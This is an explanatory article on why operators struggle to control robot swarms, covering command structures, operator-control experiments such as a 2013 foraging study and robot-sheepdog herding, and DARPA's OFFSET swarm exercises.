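# Why operators struggle to control robot swarms

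## What a robot swarm is and what it means to control one

A robot swarm is a group of robots that coordinate with one another towards a common goal and that a person commands as a group. The robots may fly, drive, float or dive. Researchers have worked on swarms since the 1980s, at first imitating ant colonies and flocks of birds. Proposed uses include searching collapsed buildings, mapping floods, and military reconnaissance and attack.

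A swarm's operator is the person who commands or supervises it while it runs. Someone flying a single drone with a joystick decides where it goes at every moment, whereas the operator of fifty coordinating drones decides roughly what the group should achieve and leaves most of the rest to software on the drones. This lets one person use fifty drones at once, but it also gives that person less control over what any one drone does, and often over what all of them do together.

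### What counts as a swarm

Experts have not agreed on a definition of a robot swarm. *Swarm Robotics*, a study by Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, uses a working definition of several robots that coordinate their actions to pursue a goal collectively. It sets no minimum size, while some experts accept two robots as a swarm and others want at least 40. Under the working definition, two drones that split a field between them are a swarm. The 1,218 drones that the chip maker Intel flew in a light show for the 2018 Winter Olympics, a world record, were not a swarm, because an external computer commanded each drone and the drones decided nothing themselves. A spectator could hardly tell the difference, because it lies in the software.

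The same test applies to military attacks. Maaike Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, suggested the word "proto-swarm" for an attack in which many machines are used at once but do not coordinate with each other.

Robots that people pilot one by one also fall outside the definition, and they differ from a swarm in how much effort they require from the operator. *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015), the first survey of the field, describes this effort in a notation from computer science. If *n* robots work independently and each needs its own share of attention, effort grows in proportion to *n*, written O(*n*), so twenty robots take twice the work of ten. If the operator can draw a region on a map and leave the robots to divide it and avoid collisions, one action is enough for any number of robots, and effort is constant, written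 O(1). In the worst case, the robots depend on one another but cannot coordinate by themselves, and effort grows faster than the number of robots. For example, when a person steers several machines that push one box, each correction to one machine forces corrections to the others. Controlling a swarm is meant to take O(1) effort, but effort rises towards O(*n*) or worse when the operator has to split the swarm or send its parts different orders.

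### One search under four command structures

How much an operator can foresee and change depends on how the robots divide the work. Verbruggen distinguishes four command structures, two centralised and two decentralised. In centralised swarms, a leader or central planner assigns tasks, either directly or through a hierarchy. In decentralised swarms, the robots allocate tasks among themselves, either by consensus or by reacting to one another, which she calls emergent coordination.

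With a central leader, the operator's order goes to one drone, which divides the wood into twelve strips, keeps one and radios the others theirs. If drone 7 detects something warm, it reports to the leader, which sends drone 8 to look as well and gives the rest of drone 8's strip to another drone. This is the most predictable arrangement because the operator can read the whole plan before take-off. The leader can also take every drone's position into account at once. But all coordination passes through the leader, so if it hits a tree, the other eleven can at best finish the strips they have. A designer can reduce this risk with a rule for choosing a new leader. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli give the example of a swarm in which the robot with the lowest tail number takes over. Such a rule works only if the new leader has the equipment to lead.

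In a hierarchy, three squad leaders each take a third of the wood and divide it among three followers. No drone has to communicate with eleven others, and losing a squad leader stalls a third of the search instead of all of it. But orders now travel in two hops, and the delay increases as the group grows. The operator still knows where each squad is, but may no longer know where each drone is.

Under consensus, no drone is in charge, and the drones divide the twelve strips by auction. Each drone bids based on its distance from a strip and its remaining battery, and passes on to its neighbours the best bid it has received for each strip. A drone that receives a better bid than its own gives up the strip and bids for another, until all twelve drones hold the same list of winners. *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026) uses an algorithm of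 this kind, the consensus-based bundle algorithm, as the standard decentralised baseline. If any drone drops out, the others can auction its strip again once they detect that it has gone silent. The operator can expect every strip to be searched but cannot say which drone will search it. The auction also requires messages and time, and drones that bid on local knowledge may divide the strips less well than a planner with complete information would.

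With emergent coordination, each drone follows rules, such as keeping its distance from the nearest drone and preferring ground that no drone has visited lately, and nobody assigns tasks. Researchers have built ant-inspired ground robots that leave traces, which repel other robots and fade with time. Groups of these robots keep covering terrain when members fail. Similarly, if four of the twelve drones are lost, the search of the wood gets thinner but continues. It can also continue without radio if the drones can see one another. However, the operator cannot say in advance which drone will pass over which clearing, or when the last corner will be visited. The search pattern is an emergent behaviour, meaning that it arises from interactions among the robots and is not contained in any single robot's program.

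Speed is the hardest of these qualities to rank. Verbruggen writes that centralised swarms find good-enough solutions quickly but distribute commands slowly. Both can be true, since making a plan and delivering it are separate jobs. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026), a review of research on very small drones, reports that in centralised groups the delay in the robots' status reports grows linearly with their number and reaches about 26 milliseconds for 49 vehicles. A drone flying at ten metres a second covers 26 centimetres in that time, which matters in a tight formation but hardly at all over a wood. If the delay kept growing at the same rate, it would reach about half a second for a thousand drones. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli rank decentralised structures as generally faster and more resilient, and centralised ones as easier to influence, but their ranking is a set of judgements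 based on interviews and earlier literature, not measurements, and it assumes that all other conditions stay equal.

Designers can also combine central and local control. Zhou and Hunt (2026), in *Facultative Swarming*, propose groups that follow a central planner while the radio link and computing power are adequate, and switch to local rules when they are not. Part of a group can switch on its own. In a warehouse, robots around a blockage would avoid one another by simple repulsion while the planner continued to route the rest. Rescue robots that pass out of radio range would coordinate locally and reconcile their findings with the base when they return. The source of the robots' instructions may therefore change while an operator is running a mission. Zhou and Hunt list the operator's absence, through fatigue, distraction or a failed ground station, as one of the triggers.

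### Control as influence on the outcome

Verbruggen uses "human control" to mean the extent of human influence on a mission's outcome. By that definition, an operator may have a great deal of control without ever touching a joystick, provided the swarm does what the operator meant. Someone who presses the launch button and then watches may have very little. She chose the term partly to avoid the dispute over "meaningful human control", a standard from the debate on autonomous weapons.

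The definition doesn't specify whose intentions count. Verbruggen illustrates this with two American air-defence systems, neither of them a swarm. Commanders using the naval system Aegis write a doctrine for each new mission that limits how the crew may use it in specific situations, and someone must insert a physical key before a missile can fire. The crew of a Patriot battery on land picks from several pre-programmed modes on a display. On one reading, Aegis carries out the intent of the mission commander, while Patriot carries out the intent of its designers and testers. An operator who selects a swarm's behaviour from a ready-made menu is in much the same position as the Patriot crew.

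Engineers distinguish direct control, in which a person steers the machine more or less continuously, from supervisory control, in which the machine handles its own movements while the person sets goals, watches, and steps in when something goes wrong. Nobody can steer every robot in a large swarm, so swarm operators mostly supervise. When the US Air Force began testing Perdix, a swarm of 103 small drones released from military aircraft, the testers were asked for a flight plan for each drone. The drones choose their paths in the air, so the planners had to get used to assigning the group a box of airspace instead. In a firefighting example from Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, the supervisor would order a swarm to secure a perimeter and clear a path for emergency vehicles, and the robots would have to work out how to do so on the spot. In 2020 researchers were still working on such commands, although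 swarms could already go to a place and take pictures.

Supervision tires operators less and leaves them freer to watch the whole scene, but it also bores them, and their attention drifts. Someone who takes over in an emergency must first find out what state the system is in, and may not have time. Kolling and colleagues still give good reasons for keeping a human involved. An operator can notice where the software falls short and may have information that never reaches the robots. Somebody also has to tell the swarm when the aims of the mission change.

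### Four difficulties and a forecast

Verbruggen, then a doctoral researcher in Brussels, wrote for European Union policymakers when the EU was funding military swarm research. Roboticists had already described the problems of controlling swarms, but people planning defence projects seldom read their technical work. She drew four difficulties from it.

Operators control a swarm indirectly, because only the individual robots physically exist. The operator changes a rule, a robot or the surroundings, and the group's behaviour follows from that change through algorithms that designers wrote. Operating a swarm is mentally demanding because the number of possible interactions grows exponentially with the number of robots, and people struggle to form an accurate picture of what the group is doing. Live updates from every robot take a lot of radio bandwidth, and reports that pass through a leader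 arrive late. If a command arrives late, the swarm may no longer be in the state the operator had in mind. Emergent behaviour is also hard to predict, so checking each robot individually does not show engineers how the group will behave.

Designers cannot solve these problems one at a time, because fixing one can make another worse. Decentralised swarms best withstand disruption of the radio link, but they are less predictable than centralised ones. Cheap, simple robots supply the numbers that armies want, but their weaker sensors, radios and processors make them harder to control.

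Verbruggen reviewed other people's research and ran no experiments. She acknowledged that much of that research took place in simulators and laboratories. The few outdoor demonstrations at the time relied on good communications and used either a simplified environment or a smaller swarm. She wrote that operational military swarms were "still a few decades away".

### Where things stand in late 2026

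Seven years later, soldiers are flying swarms on training areas. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) announced in September 2026 that the Army had completed eight weeks of experiments with a test bed of eight uncrewed aircraft. BlueBear, a Saab company, and a consortium led by Applied Intuition supplied competing versions. The Army tried them on representative battlefield tasks and plans more trials through 2027. Brigadier Kieran Sheldon of Army Headquarters described true swarms as robots "that are commanded as collaborative groups", which is close to the definition above.

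The project moved fast, although Dstl had more than a decade of its own research to build on. Janes dates Applied Intuition's contract to February 2026, and Forces News quotes a minister's written answer that the first phase ended in April. The number of aircraft is a poor measure of progress, because *£2.5-million injection for drone swarms*, a press release from the British defence innovation agency DASA, had already announced a project for around 20 when Theresa May was prime minister. Blue Bear led that project too. It would be more useful to know how often the eight aircraft completed their tasks and how much help they needed, but Dstl's announcement doesn't include those figures.

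A separate exercise on Salisbury Plain resembled the search for the missing walker. In the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026), Lance Corporal Kai Smith, a drone operator, explained that the drones fly to a location, software divides up the sector, and the drones scan it and send back images. He called the software "pretty simple". According to the British Army's *Strength in swarms*, the exercise's biggest achievement was a system through which British, American and Australian swarms could share data.

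None of this amounts to routine use in war. In *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary for the London defence institute RUSI, Robert Tollast wrote that swarms had not yet been used on any meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields. He prefers to call the present technology "Single Operator, Multi-Platform", meaning that one person directs many machines, which may have little collective intelligence. Verbruggen's forecast therefore still holds in the strict sense, but "a few decades" looks too long because soldiers are already trying out the technology.

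Businesses use the word "swarm" just as loosely. According to the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in the United Arab Emirates, the "swarm robots" that attract the most investment are warehouse and logistics fleets in which one computer coordinates all the machines. The institute develops swarms itself and has an interest in not calling other products swarms, but many roboticists agree that a centralised group is not a swarm. Verbruggen includes such groups because people in policy debates also call them swarms.

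Buyers have sound reasons to prefer a central planner. It can compute near-optimal routes for hundreds of robots in a building with reliable radio coverage. Zhou and Hunt also note that industrial certification requires behaviour that engineers can formally verify. Decentralised swarms are harder to verify in this way. In *Towards applied swarm robotics* (2025), Kegeleirs and Birattari found that decentralised swarms were not yet in widespread commercial or industrial use, after years of research that relied mostly on simulations and small robots with limited abilities.

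The civilian case for decentralised swarms is strongest in emergencies, because nobody can plan a route around a forest fire that keeps changing direction, and a flood may knock out the radio masts. The Technology Innovation Institute describes swarms that would regroup around a flare-up or relay messages from drone to drone over flooded land. Researchers from Delft, Liverpool and Nijmegen have built a modest indoor version, in which camera drones search unfamiliar rooms for dummies representing disaster victims.

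## Steering a foraging swarm by selecting robots or placing beacons

In robotics, a foraging swarm finds things scattered over an area and collects them, or collects information about them, as in a search for disaster victims. Suppose the operator sees on the map that no robot has been near the north-east corner. In their 2015 survey, Kolling and colleagues distinguish four things the operator can do: switch the robots' algorithm, change one of its parameters, steer a few selected robots, or alter the surroundings to which the robots react. Operators can also combine these methods.

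### From the operator's input to the group's response

Switching algorithms requires the least work from the operator, who picks one group behaviour from a library supplied by the designers. If the operator picks "deploy", each robot that receives the message works out which ground is closer to it than to any other robot, and moves to the middle of that patch. As the robots move, the patches change shape, so they repeat the calculation until they settle. In open terrain they end up spread across the whole area, including the north-east corner. The operator chooses the behaviour and when to start it, but not which robot goes to the corner. The mathematical guarantee of good coverage also does not hold when there are obstacles.

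To see what changing a parameter does, it helps to have a rule written out. Yadav, Jörg and Jain (2026), in *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper*, use the flocking rule that Craig Reynolds published in 1987. At each time step, robot *i* at position **x**ᵢ adjusts its velocity **v**ᵢ (its speed and direction) as follows:

$$\mathbf{v}_i^{\,\text{new}} = \mathbf{v}_i + s\,\mathbf{S}_i + a\,\mathbf{A}_i + c\,\mathbf{C}_i$$

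The three added terms depend only on the *n* neighbours within the robot's perception radius:

$$\mathbf{S}_i = -\sum_{j}\frac{\mathbf{x}_j-\mathbf{x}_i}{\lVert\mathbf{x}_j-\mathbf{x}_i\rVert},\qquad \mathbf{A}_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}\mathbf{v}_j-\mathbf{v}_i,\qquad \mathbf{C}_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}\mathbf{x}_j-\mathbf{x}_i$$

Separation (**S**) pushes the robot away from its neighbours. Alignment (**A**) pulls its velocity towards their average velocity, and cohesion (**C**) pulls the robot towards their average position. The weights *s*, *a* and *c* are the parameters. An operator who raises the cohesion weight gets a tighter group, but doesn't decide the group's shape or where it goes.

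The effect can also be counterintuitive. *The Design Challenges of Drone Swarm Control* (Saffre, Hildmann and Karvonen, 2021) describes two drones that hover 100 metres apart and are told to close to 50. Both accelerate at 10 metres per second squared up to a cruising speed of 10 metres per second. When they reach the right distance they are still flying towards each other, so they overshoot to 40 metres, back away, overshoot to 60, and repeat this indefinitely. If the operator halves the acceleration, perhaps hoping for calmer flying, the gap swings between 30 and 70 metres instead. Drones that braked before reaching the target distance would behave better, but the designer would have to add that behaviour, because the operator can change only the acceleration.

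Steering selected robots, usually called leaders, gives the operator full control of a few machines and weak influence over the rest. For example, a robot flying east might have eight neighbours, seven also flying east and one a leader that the operator has just turned north. If we ignore separation and cohesion and set the alignment weight to 8/9, the robot's new velocity is the average of all nine velocities, including its own. Eight of them point east and one north, so its new heading is arctan(1/8), or about 7 degrees, north of east.

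If the leader holds its course and all nine robots stay in range of one another, the others will have turned about 15 degrees after two steps, 46 after six and 84 after twenty. Robots further away respond much less. A robot that cannot perceive the leader does not turn in the first step, and it turns less than one degree in the second if one of its eight neighbours turned 7 degrees in the first.

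Goodrich, Sujit and colleagues (2011), in *Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams*, put the same situation into general form:

$$x^i_{t+1} = f^i(x^i_t,\,x^{\neg i}_t) + g^i(x^i_t,\,u_t)$$

Here *x* is a robot's state, *f* is the effect of the other robots, and *g* is the effect of the operator's input *u*. *f* is zero for leaders and *g* is zero for ordinary robots, so the operator can influence ordinary robots only through the behaviour of other robots.

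Designers can strengthen a leader's influence by making it recognisable, so that its neighbours copy its heading instead of averaging it with others. Studies in the survey found that this gave operators better control, although leaders that blended in did better when the robots' sensors were very inaccurate. In 2011 simulations by Goodrich and colleagues, robots switched to a different rule whenever a leader came close. This made the group responsive but changed its structure. *What Types of Interactions do Bio-Inspired Robot Swarms and Flocks Afford* reports later simulations by Goodrich, Kerman and colleagues in which the group then followed a single flocking structure, so the operator could steer it but lost variety in its structure. Without the switch, the group kept its structure but needed more than one leader and risked breaking apart.

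Operators can also influence a swarm by controlling one of its ordinary members. In *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm* (2026), each participant steered one robot left or right with two keys while the others ran autonomously. Once that robot had learned the target's location, the participant could press a button to broadcast it to robots within communication range. The other robots' programs determined how they responded to this information.

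The fourth way is to alter the surroundings, usually on a digital map that the robots consult. The operator may place a beacon, which makes nearby robots adopt a certain behaviour, or a virtual pheromone, which works like an ant's scent trail and fades with time. A beacon that repels robots acts as a simulated predator, though Kolling and colleagues class a predator with the leaders if the operator pilots it continuously. Altering the surroundings changes the information the robots respond to but leaves their rules the same. An operator can do this without knowing where the robots are, and one mark affects every robot that arrives later. In simulations, operators have used virtual pheromones to control up to 50,000 robots. However, the operator cannot be sure which robots will pass the chosen place, or how many.

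Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces*, tested a tablet interface that let people mark obstacles on a map and also push robots more directly. Thirty-one participants guided 20 simulated robots to a target past hazards, such as a spreading fire, that the robots could not detect. Tapping a map cell made the robots treat it as an obstacle, and swiping pushed all robots within a set radius in that direction for a few seconds. More than half of the robots survived in nearly 94 per cent of tasks, and more than half reached the target in about two thirds. The researchers reported no comparison group for these results, which therefore show that people can use such an interface but not how much it helps.

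### The 2013 foraging experiment

Kolling, Sycara and colleagues published a comparison of that kind, *Human-Swarm Interaction*, in 2013. They gave two groups the same simulated swarm and the same behaviours, but different ways of applying them. The 32 participants were mostly students at the University of Pittsburgh. Simulated people appeared at random places on a map, about one every four seconds, each carrying between 1 and 50 units of information. Robots could collect the information by staying close, and it drained away at half a unit a second if no robot was near. Over a five-minute mission, 1,875 units appeared on average.

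The robots started around a base station in one corner. They could communicate only over short distances, so information travelled back along a chain of robots, and the software blocked any movement that would break the chain. To collect all the information, about a third of the swarm would have had to be gathering it at all times, while the rest kept watch and relayed messages.

All participants could choose from seven behaviours: stop, move to a point, move away from a point, gather, deploy, move in a common direction, and wander at random. With selection control, the operator drew a rectangle around some robots and gave them a behaviour. Those robots stayed selected wherever they went. With beacon control, the operator placed a circle on the map, and any robot inside it adopted the behaviour of the nearest beacon until the operator moved or removed it. After 25 minutes of training, each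 participant completed seven missions on five maps: an open field, two rooms, scattered obstacles, a building-like layout with corridors, and a mixture of obstacles and structures that participants had to explore without a map.

The researchers also ran the swarm without an operator, using several algorithms. In the one they chose as the main comparison, the robots wandered at random, and any robot that sensed a person went to that person and stayed until it had collected everything. With 100 robots, this algorithm scored 847 on average across the five maps, against 779 for selection and 627 for beacons. On the four maps with obstacles, selection scored highest, with 719, against 695 for the algorithm and 590 for beacons.

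The table shows the percentage of the available information that each method collected with 100 robots. In the last two columns, the robots spread out by repelling one another and keeping away from walls. In the final column, robots that found a person also called as many as ten others to help.

| Map | Selection | Beacons | Wander only | Wander and seek | Repel and seek | Repel, seek and call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
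| Open field | 49 | 38 | 64 | 68 | 73 | 75 |
| Two rooms | 38 | 33 | 44 | 49 | 53 | 51 |
| Scattered obstacles | 36 | 31 | 34 | 40 | 53 | 60 |
| Corridors and rooms | 35 | 30 | 29 | 30 | 42 | 40 |
| Mixed, no map given | 37 | 34 | 35 | 33 | 56 | 61 |

The "wander only" column shows roughly what an operator would have scored by doing nothing, because every robot began each mission in the random mode. In the open field, robots left to wander collected 64 per cent, more than the 49 or 38 per cent collected by participants who worked for five minutes.

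As the terrain became harder, the participants' results fell less than those of the wander-and-seek algorithm. Between the open field and the corridors, results fell by 28 per cent with selection, 21 per cent with beacons and 56 per cent with the algorithm. Kolling and colleagues conclude that people adapt better to complex environments than simple algorithms do. The declines fit this conclusion, but the algorithm started from a higher result, and on the last three maps the participants' results did not differ significantly from those of the two wandering algorithms. The two algorithms based on repulsion did better than the participants on every map.

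Part of the reason is the number of actions required. About 75 people appeared in each mission. To make robots stop at each person, an operator using beacons would have to place a beacon, later change its setting to release the robots, and then remove it. That would take about 225 actions in 300 seconds, but participants with beacons gave only 39 instructions per mission. The algorithm did the same job on every robot at once.

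The researchers deliberately withheld this seeking behaviour from the operators. They reasoned that designers cannot foresee every mission and that people in the field would have to improvise with general tools, so they compared operators using such tools with software written for this exact task. The experiment therefore shows that an operator who has to assemble a basic routine command by command will do worse than a program that already contains it. It doesn't show that swarms are better off without people.

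The difference between the two human groups is more informative about control, because both had the same robots and behaviours. Participants who selected robots scored 24 per cent higher than those who placed beacons. They gave more instructions, 56 per mission, and each affected about 10 robots, compared with about 30 for a beacon instruction. The more robots an operator's beacons affected, the lower the score tended to be (a correlation of −0.45). Many of those robots had probably been doing something useful when they strayed into a beacon's circle. A badly placed beacon also kept misdirecting robots until someone noticed.

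Participants did even worse with larger swarms. The researchers ran two of the maps with 50, 100, 150 and 200 robots, and weakened each robot's sensors and radio as the number rose so that the swarm as a whole stayed about equally capable. The algorithm's results hardly changed, but participants lost about 0.8 points per additional robot with selection and 1.5 with beacons, or roughly 120 and 220 points between the smallest swarm and the largest. They did not give more commands to larger swarms, so each command covered more robots and became less precise. At 200 robots, participants who gave more instructions tended to score higher with selection (a strong correlation of 0.79), but not with beacons.

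Practice may matter more than any of this. Two people who had helped to build the system also completed the missions, one with each method. On the corridor map with 100 robots, the one who selected robots collected 60 per cent of the information, well above the best algorithm's average of 42 per cent. In the open field, that operator collected 72 per cent, about the same as the algorithms. These are single missions by one insider, so they are not a benchmark, but they suggest that the novices' low scores were not the limit of selection control.

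### Herding with four buttons

If operators lose time assembling routines by hand, designers can put more of the routine into the command. Yadav and colleagues tested this with an extreme case of indirect control, intended for groups that nobody can program or instruct, such as birds near an airfield. In a virtual-reality game, 24 participants had 90 seconds to drive a flock of 25 simulated animals into a pen with a robot sheepdog. The flock followed the rule given above, plus a fourth term that pushed each animal away from the dog. The push grew stronger as the dog came closer and was zero beyond a certain distance.

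All participants tried two ways of controlling the dog. In one they piloted it with a joystick. In the other they had four buttons: circle left, circle right, drive, and stop. When someone pressed "drive", the software drew the smallest convex outline around the flock and found its centre **C** and its greatest radius *R*. It then sent the dog to the point

$$\mathbf{P} = \mathbf{C} - (R+d)\,\hat{\mathbf{u}}$$

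where **û** is the direction from the flock to the pen and *d* is a safety margin. This point lies behind the flock as seen from the pen, just outside its edge, and the software kept recalculating it as the flock moved. The participant no longer had to work out where the dog should stand to push the flock the right way.

Participants penned an average of 20 animals with the buttons and 10 with the joystick. They also rated their workload lower with the buttons, at 9.66 compared with 11.87 on the 21-point NASA Task Load Index. The researchers had expected the buttons to help most when the flock held together loosely, but the advantage was not significantly larger there. Ten of the 24 participants still preferred the joystick, including one who said they wanted control over the dog at all times.

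The conditions favoured the software because the field was flat and empty, the program had the position of every animal, and commands took effect without delay. Even so, a loosely knit flock tended to split, and one straggler could shift the calculated centre, so the researchers had to make the software ignore groups of fewer than three. The buttons also had an advantage over the joystick, because the software had the pen's location and used it to aim the dog. Yadav and colleagues did not test a fully autonomous dog, so the software might have penned some of the ten extra animals without anyone choosing buttons.

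### Steering robots through a virtual fluid

In *Fluidic Body*, Eguchi, Yoshida and colleagues (2026) used parameter changes during operation, the method that the 2015 survey had found least tested with people. An operator cannot be expected to know what a cohesion weight of 0.4 looks like, but most people have a sense of how a runny liquid differs from a thick one. The researchers therefore made the robots behave like particles of a fluid and let the operator change the fluid by hand.

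A camera tracks the operator's hand above a table, so the operator can steer the group without addressing any particular robot. The hand's outline marks the area the robots should fill. An open hand sets a low viscosity and density, so neighbouring robots can move at different speeds and the group flows around obstacles. A closed hand raises both, and the robots pack into a firm mass that can push things. Raising the hand spreads the robots out.

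The researchers first ran the system without people, sending 16 simulated robots along a scripted route. They compared it to a standard collision-avoidance method with fixed settings, in which each robot picks a velocity that keeps it clear of the others. No single setting was good at both of the tasks tested. In 50 trials of getting every robot past obstacles, the soft fluid succeeded 49 times, the hard fluid 35 times and the standard method 8 times. In 50 trials of pushing an object into a goal, the hard fluid and the standard method succeeded every time, while the soft fluid succeeded only 18 times.

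Seventeen people then steered the simulated swarm in virtual reality. The fluid brought no significant benefit on the separate tasks. But when participants had to push an object out of the way and then bring all the robots through the gap behind it, all 17 succeeded with the fluid, in 38.5 seconds on average, and 8 succeeded with the comparison method, in 76.9 seconds. They reported about half as much workload with the fluid. They had learned how to switch between soft and hard, but worked out for themselves when to do so.

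This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of letting the group soften and harden, because the two systems also differed in how the hand controlled the robots. In the other condition, each robot followed one joint of the participant's hand. The earlier simulations also suggest that switching between soft and hard was only part of the benefit, because even the hard fluid got past obstacles far more often than the standard method. Robots in the hard fluid pull stragglers back towards the group, and the standard method has no equivalent.

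The researchers also showed the system with real robots, each three centimetres across, at a 2025 computer graphics conference. Eighty-eight visitors filled in a questionnaire. They gave an average rating of 3.81 out of 5 when asked whether their hand movements directly controlled the swarm. Their most common complaint was the delay between their hand movements and the robots' response. The radio link allowed a new command only every tenth of a second, and the two-wheeled robots had to turn before moving in a new direction. The demonstration had no comparison method or fixed task procedure, so it provides little evidence of how well people performed.

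These physical robots are also a borderline case of a swarm. Their movements depended on one another, but a laptop coordinated them by running the fluid simulation and radioing each robot its target position. It is not known whether the same hand control would feel as responsive with fully decentralised robots, which would have to exchange their positions and speeds by radio.

### Can anyone command a swarm as such?

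As far as the signals go, operators cannot command a swarm as a whole and can only influence its robots indirectly. Every command in these experiments went to a robot, to a helper or onto a map, and the equation by Goodrich and colleagues shows how an operator's input can be absent from most robots' rules.

This goes too far as a statement about control, because operators can steer a swarm as a whole. Verbruggen stresses the limits on human control but still distinguishes swarms from other groups of robots by how an operator steers them, or parts of them, collectively. The American think tank CNAS (2015) argued that human control would have to shift to the swarm as a whole as the number of robots grew. In one study covered by Kolling and colleagues' survey, operators used a joystick to broadcast a direction and speed to an entire swarm, which avoided obstacles and kept its spacing by itself.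 The joystick pushed back against the operator's hand with the average force that obstacles exerted on the robots. Operators found more targets with this feedback.

The sheepdog game is the clearest counterexample, because its animals could not receive commands. "Drive" still worked as a command to the flock because the designers described the flock as one object, with a centre and an edge, and wrote a program that moved this object towards the pen. In Fluidic Body, the equivalent is an area to fill and a degree of stiffness. Participants in the foraging task had "deploy" and "gather" but no command for "collect more from the far corridor", so they had to build that order from smaller ones.

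How far an operator can command a swarm as a whole thus depends heavily on which group-level orders the designers provided. With the sheepdog's "drive" button, an operator could only send the flock to the pen. Moving it anywhere else would have meant going back to the joystick. When asked for their ideal controls, 14 of the 24 participants proposed having both.

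## Choosing from a library of tactics: the OFFSET exercises and the Pentagon's orchestrator

A tactic is a group behaviour that designers have programmed in advance and an operator can select, as with the sheepdog's "drive" button. If the library has no tactic for what the operator wants, the operator must build the order from smaller ones, as participants did in the foraging experiment, or do without. Even when a suitable tactic exists, its designers have already decided how the group divides the ground, how it picks robots for each part, and what a robot does when its battery runs low.

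DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried out this way of commanding swarms in a programme called OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics). It wanted swarms of small aircraft and ground vehicles that could help troops in cities, and to find out whether one person could control more than 150 robots. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) describes RISE, the system that the defence company Northrop Grumman built for the programme. A second team built a rival system, CCAST, and other researchers used OFFSET to measure operators' workload.

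The exercises began in March 2018 with an indoor trial at the New York City fire department. The teams then moved outdoors to military training sites in California, Georgia, Mississippi and Washington State, and the organisers designed each scenario to need a larger swarm than the last. The fifth exercise was cancelled because of the pandemic, and the sixth and final one took place in November 2021 at Fort Campbell in Tennessee. Usually, an enemy force held a town in the scenario, and the swarm had to get past its defences and secure important people or objects inside.

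Earlier studies had found that one person could handle about eight to twelve robots individually. DARPA therefore split the work into layers. The operator turns the mission's aims into tactics. Each tactic breaks down into "primitives", the programme's term for basic actions by single robots, such as moving to a point. The primitives rely on algorithms that read the sensors and drive the motors.

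### From a drawn circle to a moving drone

In RISE, an operator who wants drones to search a few streets draws a closed line around those streets on a map of the town, using a mouse, a finger or a virtual-reality controller. This marks them as an "explore area". The operator then draws a circle, the gesture for a tactic called Overhead Scan. The software compares the stroke with stored examples and puts an icon where the circle was. With two stored examples per gesture, it recognised 95 per cent of drawings by people it had not been trained on. Nothing flies until the operator clicks the icon and issues the tactic from a small window, so a misread gesture need not become a wrong order.

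The circle doesn't have to touch the streets. The software selects the explore area (a predefined sector of the map) whose boundary is closest to the icon. This saves a step, but if two explore areas lie side by side, a circle drawn a little too far to the left selects the wrong one. The operator can correct this by dragging the icon.

The tactic then divides the area into smaller regions and creates a "move-to" task for each. By default, it uses five drones and spaces the points they visit 10 metres apart. On a square grid, a 100-by-100-metre block would have about 100 points, or 20 per drone. If the operator changed the spacing to 20 metres, there would be about 25 points, and the search would be much quicker but coarser.

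The software assigns tasks by announcing them over the radio and having the robots bid for them. Each robot calculates its bid from its distance to the task, battery level, hardware condition and a few other factors. Unlike the auction among twelve drones described earlier, this one has a central auctioneer, a program called PyC2 that collects the bids and assigns the tasks. Taranta and colleagues chose this arrangement because it makes clear which robots will take a task and reduces radio traffic, but it leaves the operator unable to command the swarm if PyC2 fails. Another company, Heron Systems, demonstrated a decentralised auction on the same robots in Georgia. Robots out of contact with the command post could still take on tasks through their neighbours.

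A robot that wins a task runs the move-to action, which works out the robot's position, plans a path and steers around obstacles. Meanwhile, the robot looks for objects of interest, whatever its current task. The design also allows one basic action to interrupt another. In an example from Taranta and colleagues, a robot on its way to a point could recognise a threat it cannot escape, stop moving to the point and engage the threat. It would do so under conditions set by the designers, although the operator had ordered only a movement.

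The table shows how much of an Overhead Scan was fixed before the operator drew anything.

| Part of the order | What the designers set | What the operator could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Area | The explore area or sector nearest to the icon | Draw an area, or move the icon |
| Height | −1, which tells the software to choose | Enter a height in metres |
| Distance between points | At least 10 metres | Enter another distance |
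| Number of drones | 5 | Enter another number |
| Which drone takes which task | Bids based on distance, battery, condition and other factors | Restrict the tactic to selected drones |
| Route to each point | The move-to action and its algorithms | Draw no-go zones |

The operator could change the values in the window but could not add settings. For example, Overhead Scan has one spacing for the whole area, so an operator who wanted to scan one street closely and the rest coarsely would have to draw two areas and issue two scans. Another tactic, Hold Position, places robots around an outline, facing inwards. By default, it sends eight robots to a height of 6 metres for 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours. Small quadcopters usually can't fly that long, so the value presumably means "until further notice", but an operator would have to know that.

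Operators could also combine tactics by linking icons into a chain, in which each tactic starts only when the previous one has succeeded, and by inserting the logical operations "and", "or" and "not". With "not", a plan can include an order that applies only if another fails, such as sending drones if the ground vehicles don't reach the square. Operators can therefore give orders that no designer thought of, but only by combining the tactics and operations the designers supplied.

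The operator could bypass all of this with one command, sent over a separate radio channel, which ordered every aircraft to land immediately and switch off its motors.

### The sixth exercise

The training site at Fort Campbell is a mock town about 305 metres across, with some 45 buildings. Northrop Grumman's team brought 274 robots: 158 quadcopters, 97 ground vehicles and 19 fixed-wing aircraft that take off vertically. Over two weeks, the team used more and more of them in missions of up to three and a half hours. By the end it was using 174 at once, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground.

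The operator sat on a roof with a laptop and a mouse. One opening plan had nine tactics and 14 drawn marks, such as areas and routes. Three fixed-wing aircraft started scanning the town. A minute later, quadcopters began three Overhead Scans, and after another minute the ground vehicles set off along two drawn routes to the north. The map didn't show the town's trees, so the operator drew no-go zones around them. In one run, 100 robots found about 600 objects in the first 20 minutes.

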